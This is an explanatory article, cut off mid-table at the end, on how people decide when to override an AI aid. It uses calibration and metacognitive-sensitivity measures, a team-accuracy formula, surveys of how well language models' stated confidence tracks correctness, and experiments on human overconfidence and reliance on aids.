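An aid with *a* = 0.9 that states 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, because 90% of its answers are correct. But since its stated confidence never changes, it can't help anyone tell which answers are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such an aid gets a perfect score on expected calibration error, a standard measure of the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

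Now suppose an equally accurate aid states 97.5% confidence in 80 of its answers, of which 78 are right, and 60% in the other 20, of which 12 are right. It is also calibrated, but a person can use its confidence to decide when to override it. Someone with *h* = 0.8, whose errors are independent of the aid's, should follow it on the 80 cases and use their own answer on the other 20. They will get 78 + 16 = 94 cases right, compared with 90 if the aid always states 90% confidence.

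The two aids differ in metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for the aid that always states 90% confidence and 0.83 for the other.

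Confidence can also be sensitive without being calibrated. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of an agent that is 100% confident whenever it is right and 99% confident whenever it is wrong. Anyone with a graded record of the agent's answers could learn from it that 99% means the answer is wrong. Such a record can correct the calibration, but it cannot add sensitivity to an aid that gives the same number every time.

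### From a stated confidence to a choice

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worked out how accurate a person can be with an aid of a given accuracy and sensitivity. They convert each stated confidence to the logarithm of its odds and assume that these values form two bell curves of equal width. The curve for wrong answers peaks at μ₀ and the curve for right answers at μ₁. If σ is the standard deviation of each curve, their separation is:

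*d* = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

The quantity *d* is the same kind of quantity as d′, with "the aid is right" as the signal. It corresponds to an AUC of Φ(*d*/√2), so a *d* of 1 means an AUC of 0.76.

Let *x* be the position of a particular confidence, in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two peaks. As with d′, the likelihood ratio at that point is e^(*dx*), so Bayes' rule gives:

odds that the aid is right = [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × e^(*dx*)

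The aid's stated confidence matters only through *x*, which measures how high that confidence is relative to what the aid usually states. If the aid usually states 99%, then 95% is a sign that this answer is more likely than usual to be wrong.

The person should follow the aid when these odds are better than their own odds of being right. The switch-point is where the two are equal:

*x*\* = [ln(*h* / (1 − *h*)) − ln(*a* / (1 − *a*))] / *d*

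Below the switch-point lie a share Φ(*x*\* − *d*/2) of the aid's right answers and a larger share, Φ(*x*\* + *d*/2), of its wrong ones. The person replaces all of these with their own answers, so the team's accuracy is:

*a*[1 − Φ(*x*\* − *d*/2)] + *h*[*a*Φ(*x*\* − *d*/2) + (1 − *a*)Φ(*x*\* + *d*/2)]

The first term counts the cases where the person follows the aid and it is right, and the second counts those where the person uses their own answer and is right. The formula assumes that the person is equally accurate at every level of the aid's confidence, knows how often the aid is right at each level, and is equally sure of all their own answers. Li and Steyvers extend it to people whose own confidence varies.

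### When the less accurate aid is more useful

Suppose a person with *h* = 0.8 can choose between an aid that is right 75% of the time with *d* = 1 and one that is right 82% of the time with *d* = 0.3. With the 75% aid, the person should use their own answer in 51 cases out of 100, because they are right in 80% of those cases and the aid in only 61%. They should follow the aid in the other 49, where it is right 89% of the time. The team's accuracy is then 84.5%.

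The 82% aid's stated confidence is a much weaker guide to when it is wrong. The person should use their own answer in 30 cases, but the aid would have been right in 77% of those, and the team reaches only 83.0% accuracy. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion because the team is more accurate with the less accurate aid.

Whether an inversion occurs depends on the person as well as the aid:

| Person's accuracy | Team with the 75% aid (*d* = 1) | Team with the 82% aid (*d* = 0.3) |
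|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75.2% | 82.0% |
| 60% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| 75% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| 80% | 84.5% | 83.0% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 90.0% |

Confidence that shows when the aid is likely to be wrong is useful only if the person has a better answer. Someone who knows nothing about a question with a hundred possible answers has a 1% chance of guessing correctly, so guessing would be better only if the aid's answer were less than 1% likely to be right. This person should always follow the aid, which makes the team exactly as accurate as the aid, regardless of the sensitivity of its confidence.

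Even so, as Li and Steyvers note, low confidence from the aid gives a person who knows nothing about the question a reason to ask someone else. The aid's confidence also matters to such a person when one of the two errors is worse than the other, because they should then override some answers that are probably right.

Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people, who each watched 100 three-second animations of dots in four colours and picked the most common colour. After answering, they saw a simulated aid's answer and confidence and could change their own. They then learned the correct answer, so they could find out how far to trust the aid's confidence. Each person worked with one of five aids. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each group's unaided accuracy.

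| Aid's accuracy | Aid's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People did better with the 55% aid than with any of the 66% aids whose AUC was 0.89 or lower. But the 55% aid had an AUC of 0.99, which is far above what language models achieve.

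In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers also checked the theory against labels that 145 people and 20 versions of image-recognition software had given to distorted photographs. Predicted and observed team accuracy correlated at 0.92. A computer chose which label to use, so the result supports the mathematics but doesn't show how people use confidence.

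People may follow an aid's stated confidence even when it is unreliable. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with scripted advice. The advice was right half the time and was labelled high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label fitted the advice (high when right, low when wrong), and people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven the label was reversed, and accuracy rose by 2 points. The labels were therefore almost useless overall, but participants still tended to accept wrong advice marked "high" and reject right advice marked "low".

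### How well language models' confidence tracks correctness

A language model can state its confidence in words or numbers, and software can also compute a confidence score from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model may be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on the other.

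In the widest survey of stated confidence, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave each of 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The AUC ranged from 0.498, no better than chance, for Google's very small Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.649. In the running example, the formula implies that an AUC of 0.80 would raise the team's accuracy from 90% to 91.9%.

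Averages like these can hide large differences between subjects. Across the 33 models, the mean AUC was 0.750 on applied and professional questions and 0.655 on formal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall AUC of 0.712, but 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science. The overall figure would mislead a chemist, because on natural science the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

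A newer model can have a higher AUC without being less confident when it is wrong. Gemma's AUC rose from 0.565 to 0.771 between two versions, mainly because the newer version correctly answered most of the questions that the older one had got confidently wrong. On questions that only the newer version got wrong, its average confidence was still 91%. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, the AUC rose from 0.708 to 0.798, and part of that improvement did come from lower confidence in wrong answers. On the confident errors that Opus 4.5 still made, average confidence fell from 89% to 81%.

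The way you elicit a model's confidence also matters. For 20 of the models, Cacioli had results from a second test that let them keep or withdraw each answer. Performance on that test did not correlate with AUC for stated confidence.

On some tasks, stated confidence is close to useless. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to work out an author's age from the writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence also differed greatly between models, so a high number mostly indicated which model had produced it.

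Calibration also varies with the difficulty of the question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that eleven models were overconfident on average, but that they were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. A stated 80% may therefore be too high for a difficult legal question and too low for a simple one. Among the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate was not the best calibrated, so a user can't assume that the most accurate model has the most trustworthy confidence.

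Even with a fairly high AUC, a model that withholds low-confidence answers to reduce errors must also withhold many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model with well-calibrated confidence has to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. In Li and Steyvers' bell-curve model, even that result requires an AUC of about 0.84.

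### Separating confidence from skill

The AUC has a drawback as a measure of how well an agent judges itself, because it also depends on how good the agent is at the task. An agent that bases its confidence perfectly on all the evidence it has will have an AUC of 0.66 if its d′ for the task is 1, and 0.90 if its d′ is 3.

Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the agent's actual d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 for both of these agents. Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence was originally spoken or written. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models' confidence ratings reflected only part of the evidence behind their answers. Mistral had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUC on the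 spoken-or-written task than DeepSeek had on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative.

Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, argue that an aid should tell its users how confident it is in each answer and how well its confidence distinguishes correct answers from errors. They draw on a 2010 experiment in which pairs of people judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast. When the two members had similar ability, sharing their confidence let the pair outperform its better member. Later work found this benefit was larger when the members' confidence better distinguished their correct answers from their errors.

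Few users would know what to do with a meta-d′ of 3.2, so Lee and colleagues suggest a thermometer-style scale or a short demonstration of one aid with high sensitivity and one with low. They leave open whether the aid or an outside monitor should supply the figure, and whether it would improve decisions. They also suggest users may find the M-ratio easier to interpret, because its ideal value is always 1. But it is the wrong measure for deciding when to override, because a weak aid can have an M-ratio of 1 and still give little indication of which answers are wrong. The M-ratio is more useful to developers, who want to know how much the aid's stated confidence could improve without a better model.

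### What people read into a model's answer

Most chatbots show no confidence figure, so users have to judge the model's confidence from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about that confidence users miss. They computed confidence from the internal probabilities of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all since superseded. Participants read each model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

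The models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates. In the running example, an AUC of 0.60 raises the best possible accuracy by only about 0.02 percentage points, so a person whose only evidence is the aid's wording might as well follow the aid every time.

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

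But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate, because they knew too little about the subject matter to benefit. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. In Li and Steyvers' theory, sensitivity stops mattering in this case.

### Can exaggerated confidence help?

If people give good advice too little weight, overstating its confidence might improve their decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes. The advice was presented as coming from an AI, but it was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated. Depending on the task, it was right 78% to 90% of the time, compared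 with 64% to 73% for people working alone.

Vodrahalli and colleagues modelled how people respond to advice, including how often they ignore it (about half the time). They then searched for the way of inflating the displayed confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate. The inflation never changed which answer the advice favoured. In the experiments, people generally improved more when they saw inflated confidence than when they saw the original figures, especially on the two tasks where the advice was best. When new participants in Britain did those two tasks, their final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the inflated figures.

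The inflation kept every answer in the same order of confidence and so left the AUC unchanged, which means this result doesn't show that sensitivity is unimportant. It only changed the stated numbers so that people would rely on the advice more. That helps when the advice is better than the person's own judgment and the person underuses it, but would do harm when the person is the better judge. Users might also learn to discount the figures. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that the method can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use.

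Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, respond to this puzzle with a different proposal, which is to fit the aid's confidence to the user's own. They assume that a rational person becomes more willing to act as either their own confidence or the aid's rises. They prove that such a person may be unable to reach the best decisions even if the aid is perfectly calibrated. Here is a small example with 100 cases:

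| Aid's confidence that the condition is present | Person's own view | Cases | Condition present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | likely | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| 60% | unlikely | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| 40% | likely | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| 40% | unlikely | 30 | 4 (13%) |

The aid is calibrated, since the condition is present in 30 of the 50 cases to which it gives 60% and in 20 of the other 50. The person's view is also informative, but the best policy is to answer "present" only when exactly one of them leans that way, which gets 78 of the 100 cases right. People are unlikely to think of this policy, because it means answering "absent" when both lean towards "present". A person who becomes more willing to answer "present" as the aid's confidence rises can get at most 72 right.

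The remedy is to recalibrate the aid separately for each level of the person's confidence. It would then give 40%, 90%, 80% and 13% in the four rows, and the person could act on any figure above 50%. The aid would need the person's confidence as an input before it could produce a figure.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call confidence aligned when the chance of the condition never falls as the person's and the aid's confidence rise. Alignment depends only on the order of the confidence values. Vodrahalli and colleagues' exaggeration didn't change that order, so alignment doesn't explain why it worked. It more likely worked because people were underusing good advice.

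*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 703 people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65. Players saw 21 of the cards, guessed, and then saw a calibrated aid's confidence that the card was red before making a final guess. The game varied the alignment by biasing which cards players saw. When their first guess was not the best one, players switched to the best one at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group.

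Those groups had also seen different cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. A better-controlled test used the same biased cards as the worst-aligned group and recalibrated the aid using data from 302 earlier players. Recalibration cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but players chose the best colour only about 2 percentage points more often.

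## When is a person's own confidence a good reason to override?

A person who is less accurate than an aid can still improve on it if they know which of their own answers to rely on. Suppose a person with *h* = 0.8 feels sure of half their answers and is right on 95% of those and 65% of the rest. The aid is right on 90% of both halves. If the person uses their own answer when sure and the aid's otherwise, they get 47.5 + 45 = 92.5 cases out of 100 right, compared with 90 for the aid alone.

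Now suppose the person is right on only 85% of the answers they feel sure of and 75% of the rest. Their overall accuracy is still 80%, but the same policy now yields 42.5 + 45 = 87.5 correct answers, so they would do better to follow the aid every time.

Overriding improves accuracy when the person is right more often than the aid on the cases they override. The aid's accuracy has to be measured on those same cases, because the ones a person feels sure about may be easy for the aid too. For example, if a person feels sure about half the cases, and the aid is right on 97% of those and 83% of the rest, the aid is right 90% of the time overall. If the person overrides the aid whenever they feel sure, and is right on 95% of those cases, overall accuracy falls to 89%.

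Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that people choose between automation and manual control by comparing their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. Someone who chooses this way will override well only if both their trust and their confidence reflect actual accuracy.

### Overconfidence and poor sorting

Researchers measure a person's metacognitive sensitivity in the same ways they measure an aid's. Suppose the people in the two examples call each answer either "sure" or "unsure". The AUC of their confidence is then 0.73 for the person who is right on 95% of sure answers and 0.58 for the person who is right on 85%.

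Their meta-d′ values are 2.1 and 0.65, although both have a d′ of 1.68 for the task itself if their errors are split evenly between misses and false alarms. The first person's meta-d′ is higher than their d′, so their confidence must draw on more than the evidence behind their answers. Servajean and Servajean note that this can happen when someone takes in further information between answering and rating their confidence. If the first person's confidence drew only on the evidence behind their answers, they would be right on 92% of the half of their answers they were surer of, and overriding the aid on that half would give 91.2% accuracy.

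Meta-d′ measures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, regardless of how readily they claim to be sure, as *Rescaling confidence* (2026) explains. A person can therefore have a high meta-d′ and still be overconfident. The table shows the results when people with *h* = 0.8 override a 90% accurate aid whenever their stated confidence is above 90%.

| Stated confidence (surer half / other half) | Actual accuracy | What the person does | Result |
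|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 65% | 95% / 65% | Overrides when sure | 92.5% |
| 99% / 92% | 95% / 65% | Always overrides | 80% |
| 88% / 55% | 95% / 65% | Never overrides | 90% |
| 95% / 65% | 85% / 75% | Overrides when sure | 87.5% |
| 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | Never overrides | 90% |

The overconfident person in the second row does worst. A graded record could correct their confidence, just as it could correct an aid's, and raise accuracy to 92.5%, but it could not help the person in the last row.

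Underconfidence costs only 2.5 points here because the aid is the more accurate of the two.

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, found that both faults do damage. They asked 732 people to estimate the chance that each person in 160 photographs was over 21. For half the photographs, 493 of them also saw an estimate from an AI that was more accurate than 94% of people working alone. Participants knew the AI was more accurate than the average person.

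The AI's estimates raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%, but 68% of the people who saw them would have done better by copying the AI. Without the AI, 79.5% of people were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points. More confident people did relatively worse on photographs where the AI was right, and less confident people did relatively worse where it was wrong.

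Among people of similar ability, those whose confidence was one standard deviation closer to their accuracy gained 1.4 points more from the AI. The largest gains, nearly 10 points, went to people who had low ability and knew it. Among people who worked without the AI, this calibration had no such link with accuracy, which suggests that it matters mainly for deciding when to follow the AI.

People with lower ability also tended to be worse calibrated, so those with the most to gain from the AI often missed out on that gain. The gap in accuracy between the 75th and 25th percentiles was 5.8 points without the AI and 3.9 with it. Caplin and colleagues estimate that it would shrink to 2.3 points if everyone were perfectly calibrated.

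The experiment shows little about sorting, because its measure of calibration compares only a person's average confidence with their average accuracy.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, applied the same measure to 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more from AI. This difference is about as large as the average gain in accuracy, which rose from 90.1% to 90.6%. But the link was weaker, and no longer statistically significant, when Martin measured calibration separately at ten levels of confidence. Better-calibrated radiologists may also differ from others in ways the analysis didn't measure.

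### Keeping the wrong cases

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested how well people choose which cases to handle themselves. In their first experiment, online workers sorted 100 photographs, choosing among ten categories for each. Some could hand any photograph to an AI, but had to decide before seeing its answer. Keeping a photograph therefore meant overriding the AI, whatever its answer would have been.

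People working alone averaged 71.7% and the AI scored 77.0%. People who could hand photographs to the AI averaged 74.0%, which was not significantly better than working alone and was worse than handing over every photograph. Someone who always knew whether to rely on the person or the AI would have scored 89.9%.

In a second experiment, 453 people also rated their certainty from 1 to 4. Those who were free to choose were right on 43%, 52%, 68% and 87% of the photographs they kept at the four levels, so their ratings were informative. These people beat the AI's 77% only at the top level, so they should have handed over every photograph they rated lower. But they handed over just 13% of all photographs and scored 74.8%.

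For another group, the software applied this rule and sent every photograph rated below 4 to the AI. This group scored only 77.5%, about the same as the AI alone. They kept two-thirds of the photographs. If they had been right on 87% of those and the AI had been right on 77% of the rest, the group would have scored about 84%. Fügener and colleagues suggest that some people may have claimed to be certain in order to keep photographs. The AI may also have scored below 77% on the photographs that people found hard.

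Fügener and colleagues attribute the poor choices to people not knowing their own abilities. Among photographs that at least 70% of people had classified correctly, people were more certain about the easier ones, but among harder photographs their certainty was unrelated to difficulty. Reluctance to use the AI doesn't seem to explain the result, because people who learned the rule but could still choose for themselves handed 34% of photographs to it.

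Feedback did not help either. In a later experiment with 289 people, half saw the correct answer, their own answer and the AI's after every photograph. They handed 12.4% of photographs to the AI, compared with 12.0% for people who got no feedback.

### Trying to improve people's self-knowledge

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, had more success with feedback that dealt directly with confidence. In an experiment without AI, 241 people judged from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers tested three ways of improving their calibration. Asking people why they might be wrong brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, as did feedback on past judgements, but inviting them to bet on their answers did not. People who received no help were worse calibrated than the two groups that improved, yet they thought their confidence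 was more appropriate than those groups thought theirs was.

Ma and colleagues then tested the feedback method on 117 people who had an AI that was 75% accurate. About half first practised on 20 profiles. After each profile, they learned the correct answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and at the end they saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

The trained group was more accurate than the untrained group, both before and after seeing the AI's advice. Before the advice, they were right on 78% of profiles, so they had become slightly better than the AI. They made fewer errors than the untrained group when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong. When the AI contradicted their initial answer, their final answers were not significantly more accurate than the untrained group's. The practice may therefore have taught people more about incomes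 than about when to trust themselves.

Trained people were also more likely to side with whichever party was more confident, themselves or the AI. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, but increased them when the AI was confident and wrong or hesitant and right. Better knowledge of one's own accuracy can therefore lead to worse choices when the aid's confidence is misleading.

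Showing people how the AI makes its predictions can also change their confidence. *Knowing (Not) to Know* tested this with 149 German estate agents, who had to predict the listing prices of four flats to within 10%. For each flat, they could hand the prediction to an AI without seeing its answer. Some agents first saw charts of how features such as living space affected the AI's prices.

| | Without charts | With charts |
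|---|---|---|
| Agents' expected accuracy | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Agents' actual accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Share of flats handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error of the final predictions | €335,000 | €184,000 |

The charts greatly reduced the average error, but using the AI for every flat would have lowered it further, to €114,000. Agents who saw the charts still expected to be right roughly three times as often as they were, and they relied on their own judgment for too many flats.

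The second experiment in *Knowing (Not) to Know* had finance and insurance workers predict whether borrowers had repaid loans. They were correct on 46% of the hard loans and 81% of the easy ones. The charts lowered their average confidence from 67.5% to 61.0% on hard loans and from 69.8% to 66.2% on easy ones. This widened the difference in confidence between easy and hard loans from 2.3 to 5.2 points, compared with a 34-point difference in accuracy. The charts mostly made people less overconfident and only slightly improved their ability to tell easy loans from hard ones.

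Confidence fell mainly among people who saw that the AI's reasoning differed from their own. In these experiments, the drop brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. A similar drop could be harmful if the AI had learned a spurious pattern and the person was right to disagree with it.

### Does using AI distort people's view of their own skill?

In an experiment reported in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to answer 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. They scored about 3 points higher than the norm for people without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026). Low scorers usually overestimate themselves the most (the Dunning–Kruger effect), but this pattern flattened or disappeared when people used ChatGPT.

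These people misjudged how well they had done with ChatGPT's help. To decide whether to override it, they would need to know how well they do without it. Three experiments from 2026 measured what people believed about their own unaided performance, with mixed results.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found signs of distorted confidence among people playing a board game. Players with an AI assistant finished the assisted round with an average of 27 of the 64 discs, compared with 22 for players without one. In later rounds without help, the players who had used the assistant had no reliable advantage, yet they still rated their own success higher than the other players rated theirs. Players who had done best with the assistant tended to do worse without it.

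*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no significant distortion in how 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test. People who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions on average, and people who had used an AI assistant without added safeguards underestimated theirs by 0.53. The AUC of their confidence didn't differ significantly between groups either. Six answers per person give only a rough estimate of AUC, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

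In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with and without access to AI predicted almost the same test scores for themselves, 37.2% and 37.8%. The average score was 51.2%, so both groups were too pessimistic. But students without access thought AI would raise their scores by 25.5 percentage points, while those with access, most of whom had used it, expected a gain of only 3.0 points. The true effect was 3.9 points, so experience seems to have corrected an exaggerated belief about the AI without changing how students saw themselves.

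Seeing an aid's confidence can also change a person's own. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's and could stay there after the AI was no longer involved. This made most people's calibration worse.

An aid can also appear to improve self-knowledge. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists with an AI model's support were more confident when right and less confident when wrong. With support, 8 of the 11 radiologists met the researchers' standard for good confidence judgements, compared with 2 without it. They may not have learned more about their own abilities, because it is reasonable to be more confident when an answer matches a good model's and less confident when it doesn't.

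Confidence formed after seeing the aid's answer partly reflects that answer, so comparing that confidence with the aid's accuracy counts the same evidence twice. Someone who wants to use their confidence to decide whether to override should write it down before looking at the aid's answer.

### Information the aid did not have

A person may also know a relevant fact that the aid has not taken into account. This is a separate reason to override, and it doesn't require the person to be good at the task.

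Suppose an aid recommends approving a loan, and 90% of such recommendations are right. A clerk learns that the applicant has just lost their job, which the aid could not have known. If 10% of the applicants whom the aid wrongly approves have just lost their jobs, compared with 0.5% of those it rightly approves, the likelihood ratio is 20. The odds that the aid is wrong rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the clerk should override the aid, even if the clerk is usually poor at judging loans.

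Information that the aid lacks does not by itself justify overriding it. If recent job loss affected 2.5% of the applicants whom the aid rightly approves, the likelihood ratio would be only 4, and the aid would be wrong in 31% of such cases. The clerk should then follow the aid, however alarming the job loss seems. Evidence against an aid that is right 90% of the time justifies an override only if its likelihood ratio is above 9.

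Feeling sure doesn't show that a person has private information. The estate agents in *Knowing (Not) to Know* were badly overconfident, even though they knew the AI used the same eight facts about each flat that they could see. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions and ignored the overlap between its information and their own. A radiologist who feels sure because of a shadow on the X-ray has no private information if the AI examined the same X-ray. A radiologist who knows the patient had surgery there last month may have some. If the aid accepts written notes, she can add this fact and see whether the answer changes.

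## How close do people come to the best possible use of an aid?

Bartlett and McCarley measured how much of the possible benefit people get from an aid when judging whether an image has more orange or more blue dots. Someone who is right 84% of the time alone, with an aid that is right 93% of the time, can reach at most 94.9% accuracy, by overriding the aid only when their own evidence is strong enough.

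Three experiments used this task, with 40, 37 and 36 people recruited at an Australian university. After some practice, each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid. People knew the aid's accuracy and learned after each answer whether they were right. In the first and third experiments, the aid gave a colour and a rating of how strong its evidence was, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, it gave only the colour. In the third, people also gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each error.

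The aid raised d′ by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments, and accuracy rose from about 84% to about 90%. Copying the aid every time would have given 93%, so people's overrides introduced about three more errors per 100 images than they corrected.

The table compares people's d′ across all three experiments with the d′ they would have had under each rule for combining two judgements.

| Rule | People's d′ compared with the rule's |
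|---|---|
| Optimal weighting of both parties' evidence | 1.00 lower |
| Uniform weighting | 0.92 lower |
| Contingent cutoff, ideally placed | 0.69 lower |
| "Present" if either answers "present" | 0.46 lower |
| Always follow the more accurate party | 0.29 lower |
| Probability matching | 0.11 lower |
| Coin flip at each disagreement | 0.27 higher |

Probability matching comes closest. Here it means overriding the aid in a random 7% of disagreements. People are known to match probabilities in simple guessing games. If a light turns green in 70% of rounds, a matcher guesses green in 70% of rounds and is right 58% of the time, while always guessing green would be right 70% of the time.

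But the people in the dot experiments overrode the aid much more often than a matcher would. Their average cutoffs were −0.54 after "orange" and 0.60 after "blue", about half the ideal values of −1.19 and 1.19. A person with a d′ of 2 and cutoffs of −0.57 and 0.57 overrides the aid on about 10 images in 100, compared with 3.5 for the ideal user and 1.4 for a matcher. This person's accuracy is 92.3%, almost the same as the matcher's 92.7%. They override too often, but mostly when their own evidence is fairly strong, whereas the matcher's few overrides are random.

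Participants did worse than either, at about 90%. Differences between individuals may explain this. If half ignored the aid and the other half moved their cutoffs by 1.14, the average shift would still be 0.57, but average accuracy would be only 89.5%. Bartlett and McCarley conclude that people were consistently too cautious about moving their cutoffs. But their evidence is a precise estimate of the average cutoff, which doesn't show that most individuals were near it.

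The ratings in the first and third experiments should have helped a great deal, yet people did no better with them than without. Bartlett and McCarley point out that it would have been enough to follow the aid when its rating was high and use one's own answer when it was low. For a person with a d′ of 2, a dividing line of 0.56 between high and low ratings gives an accuracy of 95.6%, better than the best possible score without ratings. Even a line at 1.0 gives 94.6%. People knew only that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right, and they may not have thought the number worth remembering.

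### Better aids and harder tasks

Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, repeated the comparison with aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. Only the two more accurate aids improved people's performance. However, people came close to the best possible use of the 60% aid and fell far short of it with the other two.

This irony is partly arithmetic, because a weak aid can add little to a person's accuracy, so using it poorly loses little. The table shows the accuracy of a person with a d′ of 2 whose errors are independent of the aid's.

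| Aid's accuracy | Person ignores the aid | Person moves the cutoff half as far as they should | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| 85% | 84.1% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| 96% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 96.7% |

If people move the cutoff only half as far as they should, accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points with the 60% aid and 1.8 with the 96% aid. People could therefore look less efficient as aids improve, even if they adjust to them just as well.

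That arithmetic doesn't explain what happens when the task gets harder. *Leaving money on the table* tested 127 people on tasks of differing difficulty, with aids of differing reliability. People fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was most difficult, and they lost substantial accuracy as a result.

Suppose the aid is right 93% of the time and the task is so hard that a person working alone has a d′ of 1 and is right 69% of the time. The person's ideal cutoffs are 2.64 from the midpoint, twice as far as for someone with a d′ of 2. If both people moved their cutoffs half as far as they should, each would fall about 1.9 points short of their best possible accuracy. If both moved them by 0.57, the average in the dot experiments, the person with a d′ of 2 would fall 2.5 points short and the person with a d′ of 1 would fall 10 points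 short. The larger shortfall on hard tasks therefore suggests that people don't increase their reliance on the aid enough when their own evidence gets worse, which is also the study's conclusion.

An aid can still help most on a hard task. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, which had people sort shapes into categories and used a different measure of efficiency, found clear benefits from aids on difficult tasks. The two findings are compatible. In the example, the person with a d′ of 1 gains 14 points from the aid but still falls 10 points short of the best they could do. When the shape study mixed aids of different reliability at random, reliability had less effect on people's performance, perhaps because people find it hard to adjust to an aid that keeps changing.

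### Faces and suitcases

People who match faces to photographs make even poorer use of an aid. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five preregistered experiments with adults recruited online in Britain. Each participant, working alone, judged whether each of 84 pairs of faces showed the same person. Some then judged another 84 pairs after seeing the answer of a simulated face-recognition system.

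| Aid | Aid alone | People alone | People with the aid | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 36% |
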